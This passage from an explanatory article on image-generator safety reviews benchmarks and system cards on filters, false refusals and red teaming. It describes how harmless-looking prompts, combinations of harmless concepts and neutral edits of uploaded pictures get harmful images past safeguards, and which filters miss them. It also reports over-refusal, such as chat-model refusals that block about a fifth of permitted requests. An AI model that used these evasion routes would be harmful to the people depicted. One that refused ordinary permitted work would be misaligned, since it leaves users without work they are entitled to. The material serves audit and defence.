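A system that depends on blocking may also fail more severely. XSafeAI's *A Safety Report* compares Google's Nano Banana Pro (Gemini 3 Pro Image) with ByteDance's Seedream 4.5 on T2ISafety, a set of unsafe requests. Nano Banana Pro was safe in 52% of cases and Seedream in 40%. According to XSafeAI, Nano Banana Pro tended to soften requests, while Seedream either blocked them or drew them, and the images that passed its filters were often highly toxic. A residual failure rate would not show this difference in severity, because it counts mild and extreme violations equally.

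#### Changes between versions

The changes from Images 2.0 to 2.5 resemble the change from instant to thinking mode. Overall, both new generators produced significantly more safe pictures, and the system blocked significantly fewer requests, but none of the differences in harmful pictures shown was statistically significant. OpenAI tested significance with McNemar's test, which compares two systems on the same prompts and counts only the prompts where their results differ.

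The hate category is the clearest example. With Sunburst, the share of safe pictures rose by five percentage points, the share of blocked requests fell by the same amount, and harmful pictures stayed at 0.36%. Overall, Flare produced more safe pictures than Sunburst but also a few more harmful ones, although the numbers are too small to say that it is less safe.

It is hard to tell which layer caused these changes. Between the two versions, OpenAI introduced new generators and moved from classifiers to language-model checks on requests, but the 2.5 card gives only final outcomes. The September results for 2.5 are comparable only with the September baseline for Images 2.0, a residual failure rate of 1.64%, and not with the 0.87% that Images 2.0 had in instant mode in the April test. OpenAI's *Deployment safety* page lists a separate card for the newer Images 2.6.

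### How false refusals accumulate

A harmful picture reaches the user only if every layer misses it, but a single mistaken layer is enough to refuse a permitted request. If the layers make their mistakes independently,

total false refusal rate = 1 − (1 − *f*₁)(1 − *f*₂)…(1 − *fₙ*)

where each *f* is one layer's false refusal rate. Five layers that each refuse 2% of permitted requests would together refuse 9.6%.

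The more two layers overlap, the fewer additional harmful pictures the second one catches, but the fewer false refusals it adds. If both refuse exactly the same permitted requests, the second adds no false refusals. A developer who chooses a layer because it classifies cases differently may therefore get both more protection and more false refusals.

OpenAI measured both effects for GPT-4o's image generator in March 2025. It tested the system with only the prompt and output filters, then again with the chat model also able to refuse. On prompts from outside red teamers, who deliberately try to make a system break its own policy, OpenAI reported that chat-model refusals raised the "not unsafe" score from 0.955 to 0.971 but lowered the "not over-refusing" score from 0.941 to 0.856. The table converts these and other scores into failure rates.

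| Test prompts | Harmful output, filters only (%) | Harmful output, with chat refusals (%) | False refusals, filters only (%) | False refusals, with chat refusals (%) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Human red teaming, all | 4.5 | 2.9 | 5.9 | 14.4 |
| Human red teaming, violent, abusive or hateful | 8.6 | 4.8 | 8.3 | 20.5 |
| Human red teaming, erotic | 2.9 | 2.1 | 8.8 | 11.6 |
| Automated red teaming, all | 3.1 | 2.5 | 10.1 | 17.0 |
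| Real-world scenarios | 7.1 | 6.8 | 0.4 | 0.7 |

On the human red-teaming prompts, the chat model prevented about 36% of the harmful output that the filters had let through and refused about 9% of the permitted requests that had passed the filters. It could partly distinguish the two kinds of request, but the false refusal rate still more than doubled.

#### Is the extra layer worth it?

One reason to accept the chat model's false refusals is that a user can usually rephrase a refused request, while a person humiliated by a fake picture cannot make everyone delete it. The chat model may also detect signs of a harmful purpose earlier in the conversation. Its refusals cut harmful output by 44% in the violent, abusive or hateful category. On the real-world scenarios, which OpenAI meant to resemble actual use, they raised false refusals by only 0.3 percentage points.

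But the benefit on those scenarios was just as small. The extra refusals also fall mainly on people whose permitted requests come close to a forbidden subject. OpenAI's policy allowed fictional violence and the educational use of hateful symbols, yet the system with chat refusals wrongly refused about one in five permitted requests in that category. A novelist or history teacher could find the product unreliable even if most users never noticed a problem.

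A simple calculation shows how much depends on the mix of requests. Suppose that a share *b* of requests is forbidden, that one harmful picture does harm *H*, and that one false refusal costs *R*. If the two scores are shares of forbidden and permitted requests respectively, which OpenAI does not specify, the human red-teaming results favour adding the layer when

*H*/*R* > (8.5/1.6) × (1 − *b*)/*b*

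If half of the requests are forbidden, a harmful picture has to be at least 5.3 times as bad as a false refusal. If 1 in 100 is forbidden, it has to be about 530 times as bad. The second figure is probably too high for ordinary traffic, because red teamers' permitted requests are unusually close to the boundary. The real-world changes, 0.3 points for each error, lower it to about 100.

Harmful output was more common on the real-world examples than on the red teamers' prompts, and OpenAI does not explain why. OpenAI drew the examples from its safety categories, so the 7.1% does not mean that 7% of everyday requests produced forbidden pictures.

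A ratio of 100 or even 530 is easy to accept for sexual images of children, but hard to justify for a comic that is slightly too gory. This is a reason to set refusals separately for each kind of harm. OpenAI did this at launch by not letting users edit uploaded photographs of children. It tuned a classifier to label doubtful cases as children. In a test of nearly 4,000 images, the classifier recognised 97% of the realistic pictures of children, but about one in five of its "child" labels was wrong. Some young-looking adults would have been unable to edit their own photographs, which seems a reasonable trade-off for that protection.

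Changing an existing layer can also add false refusals. In a thread on Google's developer forum, *Possible regression in IMAGE_SAFETY filtering for Nano Banana Pro*, one user complained that the system had begun to block ordinary fashion pictures, including sleepwear, and another reported a similar problem with a virtual clothes try-on tool. These complaints do not establish how often this happened or that a filter change caused it, but they show why a developer should rerun tests on permitted requests after tightening a filter, since customers may have built products around what it used to allow.

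### What developers publish about each layer

Few developers publish enough to show how their layers affect one another. The table summarises what five sets of published results include.

| Product | Results for separate layers | Harmful pictures from the whole system | False refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o image generation, 2025 | Chat refusals on and off | Yes | Yes |
| ChatGPT Images 2.0, 2026 | Both filters, separately and together | Yes | No |
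| ChatGPT Images 2.5, 2026 | No | Yes, by category | No |
| FLUX.2, 2025–2026 | Effect of safety training only | No | No |
| Gemini 3 Pro Image, 2025 | No | No | No |

OpenAI left some results out of even its most detailed card. For Images 2.0, it tested its biological safety monitor on 772 pictures but gave no figures for recall or precision, reporting only that both were comparable to those of its similar text systems. The missing false refusal rates matter more for judging the changes since 2025, because without them readers cannot tell whether newer systems avoid the high false refusal rate that OpenAI measured for GPT-4o's chat refusals.

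Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Image Model Card* (2025) lists several safeguards, including filtered training data, further training and product-level safety filters. It also describes human red teaming and checks by evaluators outside the development team. The card includes ratings for 16 image-making abilities, such as editing charts and rendering text, but no safety results for individual layers or for the whole system.

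Black Forest Labs' *Capable, Open, and Safe* (2026) reports the effect of one layer, safety training. An outside company, Cinder, tested the FLUX.2 models at several stages of training with nearly 4,000 prompts designed to produce child sexual abuse material or nonconsensual intimate imagery, and human labellers judged the pictures. The 77–98% reduction mentioned earlier compares the models before and after safety training. The five released models also had less than a tenth as many vulnerabilities as other popular open-weight models, but Black Forest Labs gives failure rates relative to the worst model tested, so they do not show how often any model failed.

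Those results don't measure how much of the reduction a user would still see with filters in place. The company based its forecast about moderation on later tests with Cinder, but gives no figure from them. The Images 2.0 results show why such a figure would be useful. Filters that do well on pictures from an early version of FLUX.2 may do much worse on the few harmful pictures that remain after safety training.

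The licence for FLUX.2 dev requires anyone who runs the model to use filters or manual review. Black Forest Labs says it may check at random whether known deployers comply, but it cannot check those it does not know about. The company has since moved on to FLUX.3, which AIAL's *FLUX.3* (2026) dates to July 2026, so the published reductions are for the previous family of models.

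## Why can harmless parts add up to a harmful picture?

A child is an acceptable subject for a picture, and so is a roulette table. A picture of a child placing bets at the table may still break a policy on gambling by minors. A user can ask for such a scene deliberately or get one by accident. Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *When Safe Concepts Become Unsafe*, call the problem multi-concept compositional unsafety. For two concepts, *v*₁ and *v*₂, they define it as

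*F*(*v*₁) = 1 and *F*(*v*₂) = 1, but *F*(*G*(*v*₁ ⊕ *v*₂)) = 0

where *F* is 1 for safe content and 0 for harmful content, and *G*(*v*₁ ⊕ *v*₂) is the picture that the system makes by combining the two concepts. A picture counts as a failure only if both concepts are visible in it and the scene is harmful.

Separate checks on the parts cannot solve this problem, however accurate they are. Suppose a user uploads a photograph of a person and describes a setting in words. One filter checks the photograph, another checks the words, and the system blocks the request if either filter flags it. The policy is:

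| | Birthday party | Roulette table |
|---|---|---|
| Photograph of an adult | Allowed | Allowed |
| Photograph of a child | Allowed | Forbidden |

An image filter has to pass a photograph of a child so that users can show the child at a party, and a text filter has to pass the words "roulette table" so that users can show an adult at one. Together, the two filters will also allow a picture of the child at a roulette table. An output filter can block this picture because it examines the whole scene, but it has to recognise what the objects mean together.

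A list of forbidden combinations would soon become unmanageable, because a thousand everyday concepts form 499,500 pairs and about 166 million groups of three. Nie, Yao and colleagues point out in *Erasing Concept Combinations from Text-to-Image Diffusion Model* (2025) that nobody has an established list of harmful combinations, and that different combinations can express the same theme. "Kids drink wine" and "boys drink beer" both describe underage drinking. A new meme or news event can also make a previously harmless combination offensive.

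### How TwoHamsters tests combinations

Zhang and colleagues built a benchmark of about 20,000 prompts around 51 pairs of concepts. They named it TwoHamsters because hamsters are solitary and fight, sometimes to the death, when forced to live together. The largest groups are hate and discrimination (14 pairs) and violence and physical harm (12). The others cover restricted goods and activities, public crises, sexual content and harassment.

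To find the pairs, the researchers had a language model take on personas of different ages, faiths, races, genders and occupations and suggest combinations that might offend or harm someone. They kept only combinations whose parts were acceptable alone. A language model then wrote about 100,000 prompts, some for the combined scenes and some for each concept alone. The researchers removed near-duplicates, generated images from the rest with FLUX.1, and discarded prompts whose images did not match the intended concepts. Three annotators checked the remaining prompts, leaving 5,851 for harmful combinations and 11,702 for single concepts. The researchers also added smaller sets of harmless combinations and requests involving uploaded pictures.

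The tests covered 13 generators. Ten of them took only text, and the other three could also work from pictures.

### Why a weak generator looks safer

The table shows results for six of the text-only generators, which the researchers ran on their own computers.

| Generator | Avoided the harmful combination (%) | Drew both concepts (%) | Safe among pictures with both concepts (%) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
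| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 58.5 | 48.6 | 14.7 |
| SDXL | 28.5 | 76.8 | 6.8 |
| PixArt-α | 21.5 | 82.5 | 4.9 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 | 9.5 | 93.4 | 3.1 |
| CogView4 | 7.8 | 94.4 | 2.4 |
| FLUX.1 | 1.6 | 99.4 | 0.9 |

Stable Diffusion 1.4, the oldest, seems by far the safest in the first column. But a generator can avoid a harmful combination simply by failing to draw it:

share avoided = 1 − *a*(1 − *s*)

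where *a* is the share of pictures that contain both concepts and *s* is the share of those that are safe. For Stable Diffusion 1.4, 51.4 of the 58.5 percentage points come from pictures that lacked at least one of the concepts. Only 7.1 come from safe pictures of both. Even those may owe more to clumsiness than to safety, since a weak generator might draw a child and a roulette table without connecting them.

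FLUX.1's result probably exaggerates the problem, because the team kept only prompts for which FLUX.1 had already produced the intended picture. The trend does not depend on FLUX.1, however. Stable Diffusion 3.5 and CogView4 were not used to select the prompts, and both avoided fewer than 10% of the harmful combinations.

Generators did worst on harassment and hate, and somewhat better on sexual content and restricted goods, where the finished picture is more likely to contain something recognisably forbidden.

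### Merging and editing uploaded pictures

Zhang and colleagues also tested OpenAI's GPT-image-2 through its API. In the fusion test, they gave the system two harmless pictures, each showing one concept, and asked it to merge them. In the editing test, they gave it one picture and asked it to add the other concept. Each row covers 510 cases.

| Request | Avoided the harmful combination (%) | Drew both concepts (%) | Safe among pictures with both concepts (%) |
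|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Text only | 16.0 | 87.8 | 4.2 |
| Fusion | 33.2 | 86.5 | 22.8 |
| Editing | 69.9 | 41.2 | 26.9 |

Editing looks much safer than fusion mainly because fewer than half of the edited pictures contained both concepts. GPT-image-2 completed 81.5% of harmless edits, so its safeguards might have stopped some of the harmful ones. But two locally run generators, Qwen-Image and Step1x, had similar gaps between harmless and harmful edits, so the harmful edits may just have been harder to draw.

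In *UniSAFE*, Lee, Cho and colleagues (2026) kept the intended harmful result the same and changed only how the user asked for it. With GPT-5, 26.4% of text requests produced a harmful picture, compared with 29.0% of single edits, 31.3% of edits spread over several turns and 34.8% of requests to merge pictures. Text requests were the safest here but the most dangerous in TwoHamsters. One likely reason is that a text request in UniSAFE has to describe the whole harmful scene, which gives a prompt filter more evidence, while the text prompts in TwoHamsters consist of harmless parts.

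Not every model followed this pattern. Gemini 2.5's rate was highest for edits over several turns (53.9%), while its rates for merging (43.5%) and text (44.0%) were about the same. OmniGen2, an open-weight model, produced harmful pictures for 55.8% of text requests but only 26.1% of requests to merge pictures. As with Stable Diffusion 1.4, the lower figure may reflect a limited ability to combine things rather than stronger safeguards.

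### What existing filters catch

To test filters, Zhang and colleagues collected harmful combinations generated by FLUX.1 and a much smaller number of safe pictures. The last column below is calculated from their published figures.

| Filter | What it checks | Recall (%) | Safe cases wrongly flagged (%) |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Original Stable Diffusion filter | Picture | 0.0 | 0 |
| MultiHeaded | Picture | 21.5 | 1 |
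| LLaVA-Guard | Picture | 46.9 | 1 |
| Q16 | Picture | 52.9 | 1 |
| NSFW-T | Prompt | 83.1 | 35 |
| NSFW-T and Q16 together | Prompt and picture | 92.1 | 35 |

The original Stable Diffusion filter, which uses a list of 17 sexual concepts, unsurprisingly caught nothing. More generally, the researchers found that CLIP embeddings of harmful combinations lay near or between those of their harmless parts, and were not always close to words describing the harm. A filter that relies on such embeddings therefore has little basis for distinguishing a harmful scene from its harmless parts.

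NSFW-T wrongly flagged about a third of the safe cases in its test. A product that blocked that share of harmless requests would be close to useless. The filter's precision was still 96.5% because nearly all of the test cases were harmful. One of the other filters flagged no safe cases, and its accuracy and recall imply that 7.9% of the test set was safe, or 79 cases in every 1,000. NSFW-T caught 83.1% of the 921 harmful cases, or 765. At a precision of 96.5%, it must have flagged 793 cases in total, including 28 safe ones, which is 35% of the safe cases. Using the researchers' rounded ratio of ten harmful cases to one safe case gives 30%.

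NSFW-T checks only words, so its high recall is also odd if the words are harmless. The language model that wrote the prompts was instructed to bring out the harm through how the two concepts interacted, so some of the wording may have revealed the harm, and plainer requests could be harder to catch.

With Q16 added, the filters caught more harmful cases and wrongly flagged almost no additional safe ones. Together, the two filters missed 7.9% of harmful cases, close to the 8.0% expected if their misses were independent.

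#### Training filters on harmful combinations

The researchers then retrained two of the picture filters on TwoHamsters. MultiHeaded's recall rose from 21.5% to 90.6% on new examples of pairs from the training data, but reached only 68.3% on pairs that were themselves new. PerspectiveVision's recall rose from 24.7% to 84.9% on familiar pairs and 69.9% on new ones.

Both filters therefore generalised to new pairs to some extent, but also relied partly on having seen particular combinations before. MultiHeaded's published scores imply that about half of what it flagged in the test with new pairs was safe. A developer could keep adding newly discovered combinations to the training data, but the filter would always be weaker on combinations nobody had reported.

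### The trouble with erasing a combination

Concept erasure is poorly suited to this problem because the individual parts are legitimate. Removing either children or roulette tables from a generator would prevent the forbidden scene that combines them, but it would also prevent many permitted scenes.

Zhang and colleagues tested nine ways of suppressing concepts in SDXL, using the ten concept pairs with the most prompts. Without any of them, SDXL avoided 22.8% of the harmful combinations. The most effective method, KSCU, raised this to 44.6%, but mostly by making SDXL less able to draw both concepts. Among pictures that contained both, the safe share rose only from 6.2% to 13.1%. SDXL's success rate at combining unrelated concepts also fell from 88.5% to 71.4%.

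Nie and colleagues designed COGFD specifically for combinations of concepts. A language model first lists other combinations with the same theme. Training then pushes the generator away from its original behaviour on those combinations, while keeping its behaviour on each separate concept close to the original. The training concentrates on the early denoising steps, when the main structures of a picture form.

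COGFD outperformed earlier methods in Nie and colleagues' own tests. In the TwoHamsters test, however, it avoided 37.6% of harmful combinations, slightly less than the 39.9% for ESD, an older method for erasing single concepts. That test used default settings on SDXL, so better tuning might improve these results.

### Who decides that a combination is harmful?

The three annotators who checked TwoHamsters were members of the research team. Their agreement was fairly high (0.73, where 1 is perfect), but people who build a benchmark together may share assumptions that others would reject.

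Some of the 51 pairs seem clearly harmful when combined as intended, such as those that reproduce racist stereotypes. Others are debatable, such as a sandstorm with a city, a child with a clown, and playing cards with gambling chips. The benchmark classes a famous businessman with a rubbish bin as harassment, though many people would call that satire. Its example of underage gambling combines a child with an arcade, where the child might be playing a racing game.

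This makes the results for GPT-image-2 hard to interpret. By the benchmark's standard, 84% of the text requests produced a harmful picture. In its own April test of ChatGPT Images 2.0, OpenAI found a residual failure rate below 1%. OpenAI used different prompts and judged the pictures against its own policy, which permits some of what TwoHamsters counts as harmful. The 84% is therefore good evidence that the system readily combines these concepts, but not that it breaks OpenAI's rules 84% of the time.

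People also disagree about harm outside this benchmark. Rastogi, Teh and colleagues (2025), in *Whose View of Safety?*, asked 637 people of different ages, genders and ethnicities to rate 1,000 generated pictures together with their prompts. Agreement was only 0.24, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The researchers deliberately favoured disputed pictures, so agreement on ordinary ones would probably be higher.

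Harm ratings differed only modestly between groups. A woman had a 55% chance of giving a higher harm rating than a man, and a Black rater had a 57% chance of giving a higher one than a White rater, where 50% would mean no difference. The larger problem was that two automatic filters and raters trained in safety policy all missed many pictures that the wider group considered biased. *Insights on Disagreement Patterns in Multimodal Safety Perception across Diverse Rater Groups* (2024) reports a similar gap between expert raters and a more diverse group. Hate and discrimination make up the largest category in TwoHamsters, so a small team of experts may be a poor guide to the kind of harm that the benchmark tests most.

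#### How reliable is the automatic grader?

Zhang and colleagues graded most of the pictures with a trained classifier, MCCU-ViT. Its scores had a correlation of 0.83 with human ratings on 500 examples from TwoHamsters, but only 0.49 on 500 examples from Nie and colleagues' collection with combinations it had not seen in training. A correlation of 0.49 means that the classifier's scores account for only about a quarter of the variation in the human ratings. In UniSAFE, Lee and colleagues used a panel of three large multimodal models as graders, and the panel's scores had a correlation of 0.96 with human ratings.

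MCCU-ViT may also have learned a shortcut from its training data. Most of the harmful examples in TwoHamsters show two concepts and most of the safe ones show one, so a classifier could do well by checking whether both concepts were present. It would then label nearly every picture with both concepts harmful, whatever was happening in the scene. MCCU-ViT cannot depend entirely on this shortcut, because it rated 22.8% of GPT-image-2's fused pictures with both concepts as safe. Still, people outside the project need to check the very low safe shares for the newer generators.

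### Harmless words in a harmless picture

Text inside a picture creates a related problem. A drawing of an elephant is harmless, and so is a sign with a coworker's name on it, but a drawing of an elephant wearing that sign insults the coworker. A filter that checks only the drawing or only the words may miss the insult.

In *Multimodal Pragmatic Jailbreak on Text-to-image Models*, Liu, Lai and colleagues (2024) found that nine generators produced harmful combinations of words and pictures in 7% to 69% of cases, and that filters designed for words or pictures alone worked poorly. Generators that wrote more legibly tended to produce these combinations more often. Generators have since become considerably better at rendering text, which makes such pictures easier to produce, but developers have also changed their safeguards.

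These rates are approximate because Liu and colleagues used GPT-4o as the grader, and it agreed with human labels on 74.3% of a test set that was half safe and half harmful. Guessing would have scored 50%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which they also tried, scored 53.9%.

### Judging the request and the picture together

A joint check examines the prompt, any uploaded pictures and the finished picture together. It could allow the adult at the roulette table and the child at the party while blocking the child at the roulette table. It could also connect the name on the elephant's sign with a prompt that calls that person a coworker.

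There is good evidence that recent editing systems have not done enough of this. *Text-Aware, Vision-Blind* (Yang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested nine editing instructions on each of 330 safe and 330 harmful pictures. Some instructions were neutral, such as adjusting the brightness, while others asked the system to blur or tone down sensitive content, or to make the picture more harmful. The table shows how often OpenAI's GPT-image-1-mini and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Image allowed the edits.

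| Instruction | OpenAI, safe picture (%) | OpenAI, harmful picture (%) | Google, safe picture (%) | Google, harmful picture (%) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Neutral | 93.2 | 77.6 | 89.4 | 75.8 |
| Reduce harm | 92.8 | 79.5 | 88.8 | 79.8 |
| Increase harm | 18.5 | 18.3 | 13.1 | 12.7 |

Both systems responded far more to the words than to the picture. When the instruction was harmful, the uploaded picture made almost no difference. When the instruction was neutral, both systems allowed more than three-quarters of edits to harmful pictures. They also refused about a fifth of requests to make harmful pictures safer, although a check that used both the picture and the instruction should have recognised the purpose.

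Sexual content was an exception. OpenAI's system allowed 60.4% of edits to safe pictures in that category and 14.8% of edits to harmful ones. For hate, the figures were 65.9% and 68.1%. Yang and colleagues suggest that the long development of nudity classifiers explains the difference. If so, systems can take the uploaded picture into account when they have a good way to recognise the harm.

A joint check still needs a policy on which edits to allow. Brightening a violent news photograph adds no new violence, but sharpening a sexual picture could make it easier to spread. Yang and colleagues say the right response to neutral edits is debatable, and developers set different limits. OpenAI's system allowed 70.4% of edits to pictures labelled as unsafe political content, while Google's allowed 34.8%.

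OpenAI has since begun checking prompts and uploaded pictures together for edits in Images 2.5. It also reports that its evaluations now focus on the real harm an output could do, rather than on matching it to a list of categories. But its published results do not show how well this works for combinations, because OpenAI groups "image-based requests" with religious satire and attempts to get past the safeguards in an "other" category.

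Training such a check requires examples whose parts are harmful only in combination. *Compositional Unalignment* (2026) describes a way to create them for models that answer questions about pictures. Each example pairs a harmless picture with a question that looks innocent on its own but becomes harmful alongside the picture. The method also produces an ordinary question about the same picture, which should help keep the model from learning to refuse any question about it.

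A check for image generators would need similar controls, such as a child at a roulette table and the same child playing a board game beside the table. TwoHamsters tests safe behaviour mainly with single concepts and other combinations that are harmless, so we cannot tell from its results whether a filter that learned to block children gambling in arcades would also block a birthday party in an arcade.

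## How is the whole system red-teamed before release?

An audit turns red teaming into a test the developer can repeat. OpenAI's account of testing GPT-4o's image generator describes much of the process, and academic benchmarks supply other parts.

### 1. Write the policy as outcomes

Testers can't test a rule such as "no harassment" until someone describes a picture that would break it. For the poster mocking a coworker, the rule might be that the user must never receive a picture that ridicules a real private person identified in the request. The test also needs pictures that should be allowed, such as a poster making fun of an invented office worker or the user's own clumsiness.

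OpenAI acknowledged that it is hard to distinguish bullying from self-deprecating humour, or gratuitous gore from violence in a documentary. It chose to be more permissive in these cases than it had been with DALL·E. Auditors need such choices in writing before testing starts. Otherwise, two graders may decide these cases differently, and the score may change even if the system has not.

For *T2I-RiskyPrompt*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) derived 14 subcategories of harmful picture from the policies of seven image services and technology companies. For each of their 6,432 test prompts, they recorded which visible details would make the picture a failure.

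### 2. Choose the users to imitate

A test built around only one kind of user can miss the problems that others cause or encounter. A malicious user rewords a refused request and tries again. A novelist asks for a battle scene that the policy allows but an overly strict filter might block. Someone else asks for something harmless and gets a picture full of blood.

OpenAI tested GPT-4o with requests from three sources. Outside red teamers acted as malicious users, synthetic conversations covered each part of the policy, and a set of written prompts imitated real use.

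### 3. Fix the configuration

The audit should test the product that users will get and record the versions of the generator and filters, the filters' thresholds, the instructions for rewriting prompts, and the policy text. If any of these changes before release, the results may no longer apply.

A product with two generation modes, two filter settings and two age groups has at least eight configurations. OpenAI, for example, gives users it believes are under 18 extra protection against self-harm and extremist content, so a test from an adult's account does not show what a teenager would see.

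Settings that seem unrelated to safety can still affect it. *ART* (2024), a study of automatic red teaming described below, varied the picture size and how closely Stable Diffusion 1.5 followed the prompt. The share of prompts that led to harmful pictures rose and fell with no clear pattern.

### 4. Collect the requests

#### Outside experts

OpenAI first tested GPT-4o's image generator internally to learn what it could do and where outside testers should concentrate. The company then brought in vetted red teamers from its own network and from Scale AI, gave them priority topics, and let them try to get past the safeguards.

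Human red teamers can notice an odd result and follow it up, but their work is slow and hard to repeat. OpenAI therefore turned thousands of their conversations into automated tests, which it could rerun with different safeguards switched on.

However, a replayed conversation can't adapt to the new system, because the tester wrote each message in response to the old system's replies. If the new system refuses earlier, a real person might try something else, but the replay continues with messages that no longer fit.

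#### Synthetic conversations

OpenAI also generated thousands of conversations from its written policies, some with uploaded images, which filled gaps left by the human testers. The human testers' set had only 25 examples about illicit activities, and the system produced almost no harmful output on them. The synthetic set had 309, with a failure rate of 2.8% when only the filters were active, or about nine failures if the score covers the whole set.

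The human testers' examples seem to have been harder to filter than the synthetic ones. On violent, abusive or hateful content, the filters let through harmful output in 8.6% of the human examples and 4.1% of the synthetic ones.

#### Harmless requests that go wrong

Most users are not trying to get past anything. ART searches for requests that look harmless but lead to harmful pictures, using two models that the researchers trained on about 15,600 examples from a public image gallery:

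1. A language model called the Writer composes a request, and the generator draws it.
2. A second model, the Guide, examines the request and the picture and suggests a change that would move the picture towards a chosen kind of harm.
3. The Writer revises the request, and the cycle repeats for 50 rounds.
4. Four text detectors check every request. The generator draws five pictures for each request that passes, and six image detectors check those.

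A request counts as a finding if no text detector flags it but any image detector flags any of its five pictures. On Stable Diffusion 1.5, 88% of ART's requests passed the text detectors, and 56% of all requests counted as findings. The share of findings was 58% on Stable Diffusion 2.1 and 63% on the larger Stable Diffusion XL.

These findings matter to ordinary users because a prompt filter is unlikely to stop such requests, so the protection has to come from the generator or the output filter. Testing only with openly forbidden requests could give a developer false confidence, since the prompt filter might block nearly all of them and leave a weakness in the later layers undetected.

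ART spends 50 rounds steering towards harm, so it does not measure how often harm happens by accident. The researchers also tried 255 captions of everyday photographs, which are closer to ordinary requests. Of the 248 that passed the text detectors, 16 (6%) led to at least one flagged picture. The true rate may be lower, because the researchers attribute these results mainly to sensitive detectors.

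Google's Adversarial Nibbler project had people write harmless-looking prompts of this kind by hand. The ART paper argues that crowdsourcing is expensive and makes it hard to protect participants' welfare. Each round of ART takes about 20 seconds, so the 1,785 requests for one generator, covering seven kinds of harm, would take about ten hours. A developer could repeat the test for each new version.

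#### Public benchmarks

A developer's private test set can show whether its own product has improved. A public benchmark lets outsiders give several generators the same requests.

*T2ISafety* (Li, Shi and colleagues, 2025) is a broad safety benchmark with about 70,000 prompts in 44 categories, covering toxic content, privacy and fairness. The researchers tested 12 diffusion models and found that they tended to produce toxic content and had persistent problems with racial fairness. Privacy protection varied widely between models, even with defences such as concept erasure.

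Fairness needs a different kind of test, because the problem appears only across many pictures. A picture of a male doctor is fine, and no output filter should block it, but a generator that almost never draws a female doctor has a bias. Li and colleagues measure this with

imbalance = (ln *n* − *H*) / ln *n*, where *H* = −Σ *pᵢ* ln *pᵢ*

Here *n* is the number of groups and *pᵢ* is the share of pictures that show group *i*. The result is 0 if every group appears equally often and 1 if only one group appears.

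For example, OpenAI reports that when prompts asked for one person without specifying gender, DALL·E 3 drew men 86% of the time and GPT-4o 79%. The formula gives 0.42 for DALL·E 3 and 0.26 for GPT-4o. The formula treats equal shares as the ideal, which is debatable, and OpenAI says its data do not suggest a single correct balance.

T2I-RiskyPrompt is smaller but has clearer prompts. Zhang and colleagues started with 12,251 prompts, had GPT-4o rewrite them to make the intended harm clear, and removed near-duplicates. They then generated images with Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX and discarded prompts that did not produce the intended harm. In their comparison, 74% of the images generated from their prompts were harmful, compared with 51% for T2ISafety. However, the prompts are less realistic, since real users often write untidy and ambiguous requests.

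The team tested eight open-weight generators and found that more capable ones tended to be riskier. Stable Diffusion 1.4 produced a harmful picture for 79.0% of prompts on average, and Stable Diffusion 3 for 92.3%. The prompt selection favoured a high score for Stable Diffusion 3, but HiDream, which was not used to select prompts, reached 90.3%.

PixArt-α was an exception for explicit pornography, with a rate of 20.8% compared with 97.6% for Stable Diffusion 1.4, but its rates for weapons and blood were above 90%. The team suspects that PixArt's developers suppressed sexual content and paid less attention to other harms.

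The next table shows the results when the team added defences to Stable Diffusion 1.4. Each figure is the share of prompts that produced a harmful picture in at least one of two attempts. MACE and TRCE fine-tune the generator to erase concepts.

| Defence | Pornography (%) | Violence (%) | Disturbing content (%) | Illegal activities (%) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 97.6 | 74.2 | 85.2 | 73.7 |
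| SLD | 87.4 | 17.9 | 39.1 | 32.2 |
| UCE | 61.8 | 37.5 | 73.0 | 43.9 |
| RECE | 39.9 | 20.0 | 51.3 | 29.4 |
| MACE | 19.0 | 1.1 | 9.6 | 15.3 |
| TRCE | 3.2 | 11.4 | 29.9 | 40.1 |

A developer who tested only pornographic prompts would choose TRCE and might not notice that it still allowed 40.1% of the prompts about illegal activities. MACE did better in the other three categories, but its pictures matched harmless prompts much less closely, scoring 25.1 compared with 30.5 for TRCE and 31.0 without a defence.

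The team also tested filters on the same generator. The final column is the average across all 14 subcategories.

| Filter | Explicit pornography (%) | Weapons and conflict (%) | Logos (%) | Political figures (%) | Average (%) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 97.6 | 84.6 | 73.7 | 91.4 | 79.0 |
| Word list | 2.1 | 22.2 | 2.3 | 17.8 | 11.9 |
| NSFW-T (checks text) | 1.3 | 11.0 | 62.7 | 30.7 | 24.7 |
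| NSFW-I (checks pictures) | 17.2 | 81.6 | 73.7 | 91.2 | 66.2 |
| Q16 (checks pictures) | 83.4 | 36.5 | 72.0 | 75.7 | 51.0 |
| Combination | 0.0 | 18.1 | 2.3 | 17.7 | 8.9 |

(The published average for NSFW-T is 17.0%, but its 14 results average 24.7%. The combination also let through more weapons pictures than NSFW-T alone. Either that entry is wrong or the combination does not block everything that NSFW-T blocks.)

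The combination was only slightly better than the word list on average, and almost the same for political figures. The word list probably did so well because the prompts stated the harm plainly. The score also doesn't penalise filters for blocking permitted requests, which is the main weakness of word lists.

### 5. Run the requests through the system

The main red-teaming run should test the system exactly as users will use it, including uploads and earlier turns of the conversation. This run measures the residual failure rate but cannot fully explain the failures. A second run can record what each filter would have blocked, without letting the filters stop the process. OpenAI published this kind of information for Images 2.0.

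Published tests vary in how much of a system they cover.

| Test | What it examined |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o, human and synthetic conversations | The system, with and without chat-model refusals |
| Images 2.0, adversarial prompts | The generator, each filter, and both filters together |
| Images 2.0, 772 biological pictures | One monitor |
| ART, main experiments | Generators alone |
| ART, DALL·E 3 and Midjourney | Complete products |
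| T2ISafety, 12 models | Generators, including some with concept erasure |
| T2I-RiskyPrompt, eight models | Generators alone |
| T2I-RiskyPrompt, defences and filters | One generator with safeguards added |

ART deliberately left safeguards out of its main experiments, which aimed to improve the generator itself, so the 92.3% for Stable Diffusion 3 is weak evidence about a hosted service that puts filters around the same generator. But in its case studies of DALL·E 3 and Midjourney, ART found harmless-looking requests that produced unsafe pictures despite the products' filters.

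The T2ISafety prompts can also test complete products, as in XSafeAI's comparison of Nano Banana Pro and Seedream 4.5.

### 6. Grade the pictures

The grader needs the policy, the request and any uploaded images as well as the finished picture. The audit also needs a rule for counting failures. If each picture has a chance *q* of being harmful and the system draws *k* pictures independently for each prompt, then

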